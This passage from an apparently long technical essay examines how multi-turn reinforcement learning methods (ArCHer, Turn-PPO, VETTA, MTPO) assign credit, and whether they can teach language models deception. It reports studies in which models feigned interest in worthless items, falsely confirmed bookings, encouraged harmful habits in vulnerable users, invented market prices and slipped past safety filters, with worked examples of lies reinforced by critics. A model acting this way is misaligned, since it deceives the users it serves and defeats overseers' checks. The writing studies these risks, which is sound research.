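| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
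| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the negotiator's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people, because more of them walked away. The negotiator with both reinforcement learning and rollouts averaged 7.2 turns with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation-only one, and it tended to repeat the same demand in new words. People gave in to this less often than the simulated partner did. They often preferred to score nothing, which neither the training nor the rollouts had prepared the negotiator for. When this negotiator reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points and the person averaged 7.1.

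### A concession that cost nothing

Lewis and colleagues report many cases where a model first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then later gave that item up as if compromising. They print one such dialogue between a person and the model that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts.

A model and a person are dividing four books, two hats and a ball. To the model, each hat is worth 5 points and everything else is worth nothing. To the person, each book is worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball are worth 2. The model first offers the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refuses, saying that the ball won't give them anything. This is the first outright false statement in the conversation, since the ball is worth 2 points to them. The model then says that it needs the hats and that the person can have the rest. The person accepts, and the model scores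 10 points to the person's 6.

Both of the model's offers would have given it the full 10 points, so it lost nothing by giving up the books. The person couldn't see the model's values and could easily have taken this for a real concession. The opening offer contains no literal lie, because it makes no claim about what the books are worth, but it suggests an interest in them that the model's values don't support.

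If this suggestion made the second offer more acceptable, the opening was a deceptive setup move. We can't tell from one dialogue whether it did. The person might have accepted the same division had the model proposed it at once, since it gave them 6 points. They might also have held out for one hat, which would have left the model with 5. The opening could also have benefited the model if the person had simply agreed to it. A negotiator that cares only about its own score has little to lose by asking for the books, and the main risk is that the other player leaves.

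In training, the opening of a dialogue this long would have received much less credit than the concession. Counting only words, the discount leaves the opening message with between 15 and 25 per cent of the full weight and the second message with between 51 and 81 per cent. A setup that lengthens the conversation receives even less credit, because every ten extra words before a good deal cut the opening's credit by another 40 per cent. But the discount doesn't turn positive credit negative, so an opening that often precedes good deals still becomes more likely.

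### Whether training created the tactic

According to Lewis and colleagues, the agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They don't report how often the four negotiators or the crowd workers feigned interest, and they say only that people in the human data were generally honest. So the human data may have included the tactic, if only rarely.

The sampling method gives some reason to think that training strengthened something the imitation-only network already did. The researchers doubled the network's logits (its raw scores for each word), which squares the odds between any two words and so makes unlikely words even less likely. A word with odds of 1 to 99 against the only alternative would drop to about 1 in 10,000. By the earlier count for the invented shop, 4,086 conversations would be plenty for a tactic that appears one time in ten but far too few for one that appears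 one time in a thousand.

The network may not have copied this tactic from people, though. Asking for everything except the ball is an ordinary message in this game, and when the imitation-only network played itself, 76 per cent of its messages were exact copies of messages in the human data. The request is misleading only because the books are worthless to this player. If a network's messages depend too little on what each item is worth to it, it will sometimes ask for worthless items by mistake. If the mistake leads to good deals, reinforcement learning will make it more common and gradually turn it into a bluffing tactic.

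Planning with rollouts may also have mattered more than reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues argue for rollouts partly because a deceptive message may be improbable under the imitation-trained network yet have a high expected reward. The agent in the published dialogue used both methods, so rollouts alone could have led it to choose the opening. Researchers could largely settle the question by counting how often each of the four negotiators, and the crowd workers, asked for worthless items and later gave them up.

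### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more commercial case, in which a developer trains a chatbot to please its users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers chose four situations where they expected trouble.

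| Situation | Replies by the model | What the model learned to do | Which rating rewarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot | 1 | Encourage the habit | The rating of the same reply |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | 1 | Agree, however extreme the view | The rating of the same reply |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | 2 | Claim success, hide the error or discourage the booking | Mainly the rating of the same reply |
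| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the risks | Partly the rating of the next reply |

The training method was a repeated version of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from compared pairs. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations with the simulated user, which rated every reply from 1 to 10. Each conversation's score was the average of its ratings. The top-scoring sixteenth of conversations supplied the good examples, and the bottom sixteenth supplied the bad ones. Every reply in a selected conversation got the same label, and the other seven-eighths of the conversations weren't used.

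An early reply can therefore get credit for a later rating. Suppose the two replies in one conversation earn 5 and 9, averaging 7, while those in another earn 7 and 6, averaging 6.5. If the cut-off for the top group is 6.8, the reply that earned 5 becomes a good example and the reply that earned 7 does not. As with any whole-conversation credit, only averaging over many conversations can show whether the first reply helped produce the 9.

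The one-reply conversations required no credit assignment across turns, yet they produced some of the most alarming behaviour. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, asked whether she could take medicines from work and sell them to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed. It had learned this solely from high ratings for its replies.

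The false booking confirmation came from two-turn conversations, but it also brought an immediate reward, because the user believed that the flight or table was booked and gave a good rating. The short conversation favored the lie because it ended before the user could discover that there was no booking. If the reward had also included the user's later complaint, accurate credit assignment would have penalized the lie, as it did in the laptop shop when misled buyers returned their purchases.

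Only the advice conversations come close to a deceptive setup move. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model's first reply, another model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their rating of the model's next reply. A first reply that leaves out the risks can therefore earn a reward one turn later. During training, the model learned to do this and greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

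Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to turn out well so reliably. The first reply also received its own rating, and they don't report how much of the gain came from each rating. Training with a shared label produced a manipulative first reply in a setting where the later turn could reward it, but the immediate rating may have contributed.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In early experiments, training the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably. The researchers attribute the problem to the imperfect ratings, not to KTO, and expect stronger training methods to make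 the manipulation more effective.

### Two users in a hundred

Because most people who talk to a therapy chatbot probably don't want it to encourage their addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users, the vulnerable ones, rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot could read short notes about each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

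The model could learn this targeting without finer credit assignment because the notes were part of the prefix. It could learn one response for prefixes that mentioned gullibility and another for the rest. The notes didn't have to mention gullibility, either. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, and so less likely to try the rewarded behaviour.

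Other follow-up experiments removed the notes and used a second turn. When the opening messages contained only faint clues, the model struggled to tell vulnerable users from the others in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn ones. When both groups had identical openings, the model could learn who was vulnerable only from how the user responded to its first reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. The model could therefore use the first exchange to decide how to act in the second. These results don't show that it learned to shape its first reply as a test, since the user's response might have been revealing whatever the model had said.

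The trained models were hard to detect with ordinary evaluations. Their scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The researchers also had a therapy model write private notes before replying. The notes almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, though some showed a willingness to manipulate the user towards that supposed good.

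### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The first safeguard, mixing general safety examples into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried vetoes based on a plain instruction, a longer set of principles and a graded harm score. These often reduced the harm, but none was consistently the best. A vetoed reply gets no credit rather than negative credit, so training doesn't push the model away from it. Another variant used the vetoed conversations as bad examples, but this wasn't clearly better.

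In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from learning to claim false successes. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter could see the failed tool call and was explicitly told that hiding an error from the user was deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. This real result is much like the one in the invented shop, where a judge who caught one phrasing of a lie more often than another made the second phrasing more common.

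Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. It removed most of the seriously harmful examples, and the remaining conversations were much milder than what the trained model later produced. The researchers conclude that the model had generalised from borderline cases that the filter classified as harmless. If so, assigning credit more precisely within the remaining conversations wouldn't have helped, because slightly more indulgent replies still received higher ratings.

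### Invented market prices

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SocialRL, a method for training a model with 4 billion parameters to negotiate on someone's behalf. They used it on six tasks, including the game of books, hats and balls. Each negotiation ends in a single reward, but PPO with a separate critic distributes the credit, so tokens don't all receive the same signal.

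They describe firmer bargaining in the books-and-hats game, with fewer sudden concessions after a refusal, rather than feigned interest. Bluffing appeared in another task, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item listed on Craigslist. The buyer's reward depends only on how far the final price falls from the listing price towards a private target. In one example, the seller listed an item at \$275 and the buyer's target was \$209. The untrained model opened at \$209 and paid \$275. The trained model opened at \$150, rejected \$250 and paid \$190.

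The trained buyer made up some of its arguments, referring to market prices or comparable items although the task contained no such information. An invented comparison can work as a setup move, because it makes a low offer look reasonable and earns reward only when the seller agrees to a lower price. Hua and colleagues list the bluffing as a limitation of their method but don't count the invented references separately from vaguer ones.

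Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have introduced the bluff. Before PPO, the researchers trained the model to imitate example negotiations, which raised the share of messages mentioning the market from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent. PPO then moved the model towards phrases such as "final offer", which rose to 13.3 per cent of messages. These could also be bluffs if the buyer would have paid more, but the figure doesn't distinguish bluffs from genuine limits.

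When Hua and colleagues applied PPO directly to the original model, without the imitation step, it didn't improve at the Craigslist task because it rarely made the low opening offers that the task rewards. Only 3 per cent of its first offers were below its target. Imitation raised that to 71 per cent, and PPO then raised it to 78. A critic couldn't make up for the rarity of the tactic, and the same would be true of a lie that the model almost never told.

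### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also learn from an outcome without any change to its parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent was given its real abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents claimed. After one bidding session, an agent read the record, analyzed why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. The agent assigns credit by reasoning. It sees only one result, but it can use its existing knowledge of selling to judge which claim was responsible.

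The six models' win rates rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent without anyone mentioning deception, and the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 36–64 per cent to 48–78 per cent. Before any rewriting, 84–94 per cent of sessions already contained at least one deceptive claim, so the agents were mostly doing more of what they already did, although Ying and colleagues describe the increase as deception emerging spontaneously.

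It's also unclear how much the extra deception contributed to the wins, because an agent that has just read a whole session may write a better bid anyway. When the researchers steered the rewriting towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every time, but its bids still weren't honest. The auditor, also GPT-4o, found deceptive content in fewer of Gemini's turns than without steering, but counted more deceptive claims per session. Ying and colleagues interpret that count as a sign of how much rhetorical effort honesty takes, though they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

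The experiment provides little evidence about early moves with delayed rewards. The paper's figures for the agents before rewriting come from single-turn bidding, in which each agent submits one proposal without dialogue. A false claim in that proposal can win the contract directly.

### How far a shared score can reach

The booking conversations clearly show that one reward per conversation was enough to teach deception that benefits the model in the same turn. The best evidence for deception that benefits it one turn later is the advice experiment, where both replies shared one label and the model learned to leave out risks before the user acted. The feigned interest in worthless books would be evidence that such learning extends to a short negotiation, if the training rather than the rollouts produced it.

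In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained models on longer conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the models didn't become significantly more harmful than in conversations of one or two turns. The researchers suspect that their method didn't optimize well enough at that length, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. They cite ArCHer, which gives each turn its own credit, as an example of such methods.

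Their explanation fits the earlier point that whole-conversation credit gets noisier as conversations get longer. But they didn't test a finer-grained credit method on the same ten-step conversations, and training can become unstable for other reasons, such as simulated users who behave less realistically as a conversation goes on. Whether coarse credit can teach deception also depends on what the model has to discover. Leaving out a risk is a small change to an ordinary reply, and asking for extra books is a normal way to open a negotiation, so random sampling will produce both fairly often. None of these experiments required a model to find two unusual moves, several turns apart, that earn reward only in combination. Coarse credit should have the most trouble teaching that kind of deception, and so far there is no evidence that it can.

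## ArCHer: scoring turns with a critic and training tokens against it

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the methods that Williams and colleagues had in mind. The method, short for Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure, trains language models that have to act over many turns, for example by finding out what a user wants before answering. A critic estimates how much each whole message contributes to later rewards, and the policy learns, token by token, to write messages that get high estimates.

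ArCHer is designed to address two problems. PPO discards its conversations after each update, so it keeps needing new ones, each with a person or a simulator on the other side. Some older methods could reuse conversations, but they either treated every token as an action and had to pass a reward back through hundreds of steps, or treated every message as an action and had to search for the best one among too many to list. ArCHer's critic scores whole turns, which keeps the number of steps small, and its policy chooses one token at a time, which avoids the search.

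### One round of training

At the start of each round, the current policy takes part in a batch of conversations, 128 in most of the experiments. The program splits each conversation into turns and saves each turn in a replay buffer $\mathcal D$ as a record $(s,a,r,s')$, which contains the prefix, the message, the reward and the next prefix. The buffer also contains records from earlier rounds.

The critic has two parts. The Q-model scores a message in its context, and the value model scores a prefix before the next message. The Q-model learns by temporal-difference backups, so its target for one turn includes the value model's estimate for the next:

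$$J_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\right]$$

The value model learns the average score of the messages that the policy would now send from a stored prefix:

$$J_V=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

The bars mark delayed copies that slowly follow the trained models. Without the delay, every update would shift the target of the next one, and small errors could grow. Zhou and colleagues also train two versions of each part and use the lower of the two estimates, because learned Q-values tend to be too high.

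Finally, the policy writes new messages for prefixes from the buffer. Each message earns its estimated advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, as a reward at its end, and training maximises

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\sum_i\log\pi(a^i\mid s,a^{<i})\right]$$

where $a^i$ is the message's $i$-th token and the advantage counts as a fixed number. Every token in the message gets the same weight, so this is turn-level credit. The step closely resembles ordinary training on single responses, with an estimate of the conversation's later rewards in place of the reward model's score. Nobody replies to these new messages, so the update depends entirely on the critic's estimates.

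An optional baseline adds token-level credit. It predicts the advantage from the part of the message already written, and the program subtracts that prediction:

$$J_b=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\big(A(s,a)-b(s,a^{<i})\big)^2\right],\qquad \hat A_i=A(s,a)-b(s,a^{<i})$$

In the invented shop, the false claim about the battery had an advantage of $+0.09$. The word "new" would keep that credit, because the baseline can't predict the word beforehand. Once the word appears, an accurate baseline predicts the full 0.09, so the rest of the message gets no credit. The baseline helped considerably in a game where the model had to ask longer and more varied questions.

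### From the sale back to turn 1

Suppose a five-turn conversation ends in a sale, the discount is 0.95 per turn, and the critic's estimates all start at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, also assume that each backup fits its targets exactly and that the assistant would always repeat the recorded messages.

The first backup raises the Q-value of the fifth message to 1, because that turn has the reward, and leaves the other four targets at zero. The value model then raises its estimate for the fifth prefix to 1, so the second backup gives the fourth message $0.95\times1=0.95$. The third backup gives the third message 0.90, the fourth gives the second message 0.86, and the fifth gives the opening message about 0.81. If each turn had 100 tokens and every token were a separate step, the reward would need 401 backups to reach the last token of turn 1. Real critics are neural networks, which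 update many similar prefixes at once, so these counts are only a rough guide to the difference between turn-level and token-level backups.

With many stored conversations, the Q-value of the false claim becomes an average over the customers who believed it and those who didn't. Without a discount, it approaches 0.6 and the value of the opening prefix approaches 0.51, so the claim's advantage approaches $+0.09$ whatever this customer replied. In the earlier calculation, this noise-free credit needed only one false claim, while final outcomes needed 119. The critic still has to learn the 0.6 from noisy sales, but it can use every relevant conversation in the buffer. The discount of 0.95 shrinks the advantage to about $+0.07$.

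### Old conversations and new lies

The outcomes of old conversations reflect how an earlier version of the policy continued them, which may differ from how the current policy would. Temporal-difference backups reduce this problem by estimating the value of the rest of the conversation with the value model, which averages over messages the current policy would send. Zhou and colleagues also tried training the critic directly on final outcomes, using only conversations from the three latest policies to keep the outcomes relevant. The policy sometimes improved faster at first, because the reward reached early turns at once, but later it did not improve reliably.

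The same property could help a model learn a deceptive setup move whose payoff depends on a later lie. Suppose friendly advice at turn 1 raises the share of trusting customers from 20 to 60 per cent. Trusting customers buy 90 per cent of the time if the assistant later lies to them and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Wary customers buy 40 per cent of the time either way. If the assistant lies to a trusting customer with probability $p$, the friendly opening raises expected sales by

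$$(0.6-0.2)\times(0.9-0.4)\times p=0.2\,p$$

At first the assistant rarely lies, say with $p=0.01$, and the friendly opening gains only 0.002. But one customer in five is trusting even without that opening, so the lie can still become common. When $p$ reaches 0.9, the opening gains 0.18.

Training on final outcomes would need new conversations in which the assistant builds trust and then lies. ArCHer could raise the credit for building trust using old conversations in which the assistant built trust and never lied. To train the value model, it would sample the current policy's next messages at the points where the customer trusted the assistant. Most of those messages would now be lies, and the Q-model would score them from what it had learned about other trusting customers. The two moves would never have to occur in the same conversation. This follows from the algorithm if the critic generalises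 well enough, but nobody seems to have tested it. The possibility weakens the earlier argument that if each move appears in one conversation in a hundred, training would have to wait for the one in ten thousand that contains both.

### A bound on the critic's errors

Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for scoring whole messages. They compare two critics that learn by repeated one-step backups, one over turns and one over tokens, and bound the mean squared error of each critic's advantages. For the token critic, the bound is

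$$B_{\text{token}}=\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon+\sqrt\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{1/L})\sqrt L}\right),\qquad B_{\text{turn}}=\frac{B_{\text{token}}}{\gamma\sqrt L}$$

where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message, $\gamma$ is the discount per turn, and $\epsilon$ is a statistical error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of stored turns. The worst-case squared error of the token critic is therefore larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6. In terms of ordinary error it is about 2.8.

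The theorem's first main assumption is Bellman completeness, which means the critic can exactly represent the result of a backup from any estimates it can represent. If this holds for tokens, it also holds for turns, so the assumption is weaker for the turn critic. The second is that the stored data cover everything the current policy does, which is an equally strong assumption for both critics. To make the two settings equivalent, the proof pads all messages to the same length $L$ and sets the token discount to $\gamma^{1/L}$.

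Comparing upper bounds doesn't show that the real errors differ by this factor. Both bounds become infinite at $\gamma=1$, the usual setting in language-model training. The theorem also doesn't cover PPO critics that learn from final outcomes.

It also guarantees little about a rare lie. The error is an average over the policy's own behaviour, so if one conversation in 1,000 contains the false claim and the critic completely misses its advantage of 0.1, this adds only $0.1^2/1000$, or 0.00001, to the average. The second assumption is harder to satisfy when lies are becoming more common. If they make up 0.1 per cent of the stored messages in some situation but 10 per cent of those the policy now writes there, $\epsilon$ is at least 100 times larger than it would be with matching data.

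### Twenty Questions in fewer than 1,000 games

The 2024 experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The main policy was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, and the critic used RoBERTa, a model of similar age. There were five tasks:

- Twenty Questions, in which the model had to identify one of 157 household objects by asking yes-or-no questions
- a version of that game with only ten objects
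- Guess My City, with 100 cities and free-form answers
- a text adventure about a murder
- WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model searches for a requested product and buys it

Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with three other training methods. Token-level PPO trained only on fresh conversations. Filtered imitation trained the model to copy the top-scoring tenth of recent conversations. CHAI, an earlier dialogue method, trained a critic on whole messages, like ArCHer, but left the policy frozen. It sampled five candidate messages from that policy and sent the one with the highest Q-value. The researchers also tried a token-level deep Q-network but left it out of the results because its success rate never rose above zero. They mentioned implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), another token-level method that reuses data, only to compare speed. ILQL took more than ten days to converge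 on one task, while filtered imitation took less than one day.

ArCHer matched the best alternative on the text adventure and finished ahead of all the alternatives on the other tasks. The main learning curves show the median of three training runs. In the ten-object game, a policy based on Mistral 7B learned much faster than one based on GPT-2, which suggests that the method can benefit from larger models.

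ArCHer's most striking reported result is in Twenty Questions, where each question that fails to name the object loses one point and scores run from 0 down to $-20$. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average just above $-17$, while ArCHer reportedly needed fewer than 1,000. However, $-17$ is a weak score. In separate experiments on recorded games, plain imitation scored $-16.8$ and the best version of ArCHer scored $-14.1$. The sample count is also hard to reconcile with the published settings, which list 20 warm-up rounds of 128 conversations, or 2,560 in total, before the policy's first update.

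### Data reuse or better credit?

Data reuse alone could explain much of the hundredfold difference between ArCHer and PPO. ArCHer reused its data, while PPO needed at least 1,024 fresh games for each stable update, so 1,000 games wouldn't have been enough for one. Zhang's survey presents the result as evidence for finer credit, contrasting ArCHer with PPO trained on "episode-level rewards", but PPO's critic already gave token-level credit.

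The settings may have handicapped PPO as well. Its discount and trace weight were both 0.95. If the software applied them per token, a token written 50 tokens before a change in the outcome would get $(0.95\times0.95)^{50}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of the credit. Setting both to 1 would have made the comparison fairer.

Other comparisons help separate the effect of reusing data from the effect of the critic. Filtered imitation also reused data but had no critic. It improved quickly and then levelled off below ArCHer, so reuse seems to account for much of the early speed and the critic for some of the later improvement. CHAI had the same kind of critic and replay buffer as ArCHer. It improved faster at first but often finished lower, probably because choosing among five messages from a frozen policy limits how much it can improve. When the researchers limited ArCHer's buffer to the latest 48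 conversations in Guess My City, training became unstable. Enlarging the buffer fixed this, but beyond a certain size, more data made no difference.

The ArCHer experiments don't include a working token-level critic with the same access to old conversations. The closest is the failed Q-network, but one failed method is weak evidence about token-level credit in general. Turn-PPO is a cleaner test because it reuses old conversations no more than ordinary PPO does.

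### Turn-PPO changes the unit of credit

Turn-PPO (Li and colleagues, December 2025) collects fresh data for each update and then discards it, as PPO does. Its critic learns to predict the discounted reward from each turn onward, given the prefix just before the message. Unlike ArCHer, Turn-PPO has no Q-model to score messages directly. It computes a message's credit from how the value estimates change in the turns that follow, so the credit still depends on what the user happened to reply.

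The clipping rule changes too. Ordinary PPO limits how far each token's probability can move, while Turn-PPO multiplies the ratios of all the tokens and limits the product:

$$\rho_n=\prod_{i}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_n^i\mid s_n,a_n^{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_n^i\mid s_n,a_n^{<i})}$$

With token clipping at 0.2, each token in a ten-token message could become 1.2 times as likely before the incentive stopped, which would make the message about six times as likely. Clipping over the whole turn stops the incentive when the message is 1.2 times as likely. A newly rewarded lie might therefore spread more slowly from one batch to the next, even though its credit is more accurate.

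Li and colleagues tested the method on WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a bad move can't always be undone. GRPO training collapsed in three of their five settings. In the other two, it did about as well as token-level PPO, so trajectory-level credit could work when training remained stable. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO's advantages or dropping the drift penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and using more varied questions in each batch only delayed it.

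Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO in all five settings, by 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, where the maximum reward is 1, and by more on Sokoban. Both methods used fresh data, so data reuse can't explain the gain, but the different clipping rule might. Turn-PPO also had more room for tuning, since Li and colleagues found that a discount of 0.99 and a trace weight of 0.9 worked well for turns but had to fix both at 1 for tokens. They don't report how much their averages vary between training runs.

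### VETTA adds differences within a turn

VETTA, the 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, combines both units of credit. One critic has two outputs, a value for each turn and a value for each token, and each output learns from its own targets. The program calculates an advantage from each and then adds them in a particular way:

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\frac1{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}}\right)$$

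Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token, $L_k$ is the number of tokens in the message, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the token part. The bracket, called the centred token residual, averages to zero because the message's mean is subtracted. The turn advantage alone therefore determines the average credit, and the residual only redistributes credit among the tokens.

Suppose the false battery claim is ten tokens long and "new" is the fourth. An accurate critic estimates 0.51 before each of the first four tokens and 0.60 before each of the other six, because the text then contains the lie. With VETTA's token discount and trace weight of 1, each token's residual is the mean of the ten estimates minus the estimate before that token. The mean is 0.564, so the first four tokens get $+0.054$ and the rest get $-0.036$. Adding the turn's $+0.09$ with $\alpha=1$ gives 0.144 for the first four tokens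 and 0.054 for the rest.

The words "The battery is" get as much credit as "new". This does no harm on average, because the same words also appear in honest answers, where their credit is negative. But "new" gets 0.144 when its true advantage is 0.09, and the excess would be larger if the word came earlier in the message. The residual seems to push the model harder towards the decisive word without measuring the word's effect exactly. Chen and colleagues note in an appendix that the residual does not identify what would happen if another token replaced this one.

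The table compares token-level PPO, Turn-PPO and VETTA. The first five rows give the average rewards that Li and colleagues measured, and the last three give the success rates that Chen and colleagues measured. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Task and model | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 | |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 | |
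| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 | |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.29 | |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 | |
| Sokoban from images, reward only at the end | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban from images, rewards along the way | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

In the last three rows, going from token-level to turn-level credit made a much larger difference than adding the residual. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA solved 95.5 per cent of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, compared with 94.3 per cent for Turn-PPO. On WebShop, VETTA reached 76.0 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for token-level PPO and 75.2 per cent for a method that gets turn-level credit from group comparisons, without a critic. The reported spreads come from sampling the same trained model several times, so they don't show how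 much the results would change if training were repeated.

Another WebShop experiment, with a smaller model, suggests that training the critic well matters at least as much as choosing between token-level and turn-level credit. When the policy used only token-level credit, adding the turn-value targets to the critic's training raised success from 44.8 to 67.4 per cent. When the policy used only turn-level credit, adding the token-value targets lowered success from 68.0 to 59.8 per cent. The centred combination of the two advantages reached 72.8 per cent, while simply adding them reached 55.0. Each figure comes from one trained model. The best $\alpha$ varied with the task. Raising it from 1 to 3 improved WebShop success from 59.7 to 73.8 per cent but reduced ALFWorld success from 91.9 to 79.8.

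Chen and colleagues also shrank the critic to the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which cut its computing time by about 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop. The small critics did better than the full-sized ones on both tasks. This removes some of the extra computation that led developers to prefer GRPO. These results don't show whether two layers are enough to tell a convinced customer from a merely polite one, which is probably harder than recognising progress through a household task.

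### What the critic would learn about a false opening

None of these tasks measures deception. Sokoban has no one to deceive, and a model gains nothing in Twenty Questions by misleading the player who knows the answer. The results show that turn-level critics can help models learn from delayed rewards, so they could plausibly also help models learn lies that earn reward only in later turns, but the size of that effect is unknown.

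In the shop example, an accurate critic would give the false claim its $+0.09$, because the loss functions don't depend on whether a statement is true. If the assistant's instructions include the battery's true age, the critic could learn to distinguish a false claim from an honest one, but only to the extent that this helped it predict the reward, for instance if misled customers often returned their laptops.

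ArCHer could reinforce a lie without telling it to many customers. The policy writes new messages for old prefixes, so a false claim might appear in hundreds of drafts when the buffer contains only a few real cases. If the critic had correctly learned from those cases, or from honest messages with a similar effect, that the claim leads to higher reward, the policy would start using the lie more often after very few conversations. If the critic was wrong, training on the drafts would reinforce its mistake until new conversations corrected it.

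Using the lower of two estimates gives some protection against reinforcing the rare false claim. Suppose two Q-models score the claim at 0.7 and 0.5, and both value models put the opening at 0.51. The lower estimate gives the claim an advantage of $-0.01$, while the average would give it $+0.09$. This protection disappears as more cases accumulate and the two estimates converge. It may also be weak from the start, because ArCHer's paired critics share one encoder and could have the same error.

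In the earlier example with the inspection report, the critic estimated the lie's advantage at about $+0.08$, when the true value was about $-0.13$. ArCHer is exposed to this error because it takes the credit for turn 1 entirely from the critic. Turn-PPO, with a trace weight of 0.9, also includes prediction errors from later turns. If the critic's mistake becomes apparent only at the end of turn 5, the lie still receives $0.9^4$, or about two-thirds, of the correction. Its average credit then falls to about $-0.05$, which has the right sign. Whether a method reinforces a lie that lowers expected reward can therefore depend on how heavily it relies on the critic's estimates.

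Zhang warns more generally that a critic's estimates are predictions, and that they show what an action caused only if someone has checked them against actual continuations or interventions. This matters most when developers fill ArCHer's buffer with existing transcripts before training, as the method allows, because human sellers may have chosen whom to lie to. (MTPO, which learns from preferences between whole conversations, also uses a turn-level value model.)

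In Guess My City, a second language model plays the person from the hidden city and isn't supposed to name it. Zhou and colleagues found that the guessing model easily learned to trick its partner into saying the name, an unintended result that was the closest thing to deception in these experiments. If the guesser still had to repeat the name to win, the reward for the trick came one turn later. The researchers replaced any answer containing the name with a fixed refusal. They don't describe the trick in detail or say which training methods led to it, so it isn't clear whether the turn-level critic contributed.

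## MTPO: learning from preferences between whole conversations

ArCHer and the methods that followed it need a numerical reward to learn from, such as one given for a sale or a solved puzzle. Many conversations don't produce one. It's hard to say whether a lesson deserves six points or seven, but people can usually say which of two lessons was better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns from such comparisons.

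In ordinary preference training, a judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Shani and colleagues argue that the judge often can't tell at that point which reply is better. In their example, a seller's opening price looks too high on its own but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. They make the same point about clarifying questions. In MTPO, the judge therefore compares two conversations only after both have ended.

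The high opening price, like a deceptive setup move, helps only later in the conversation. Asking a lot isn't lying, though saying "I can't go any lower" may be, and MTPO gives credit for either if the judge prefers how the conversation ends.

### A game between two policies

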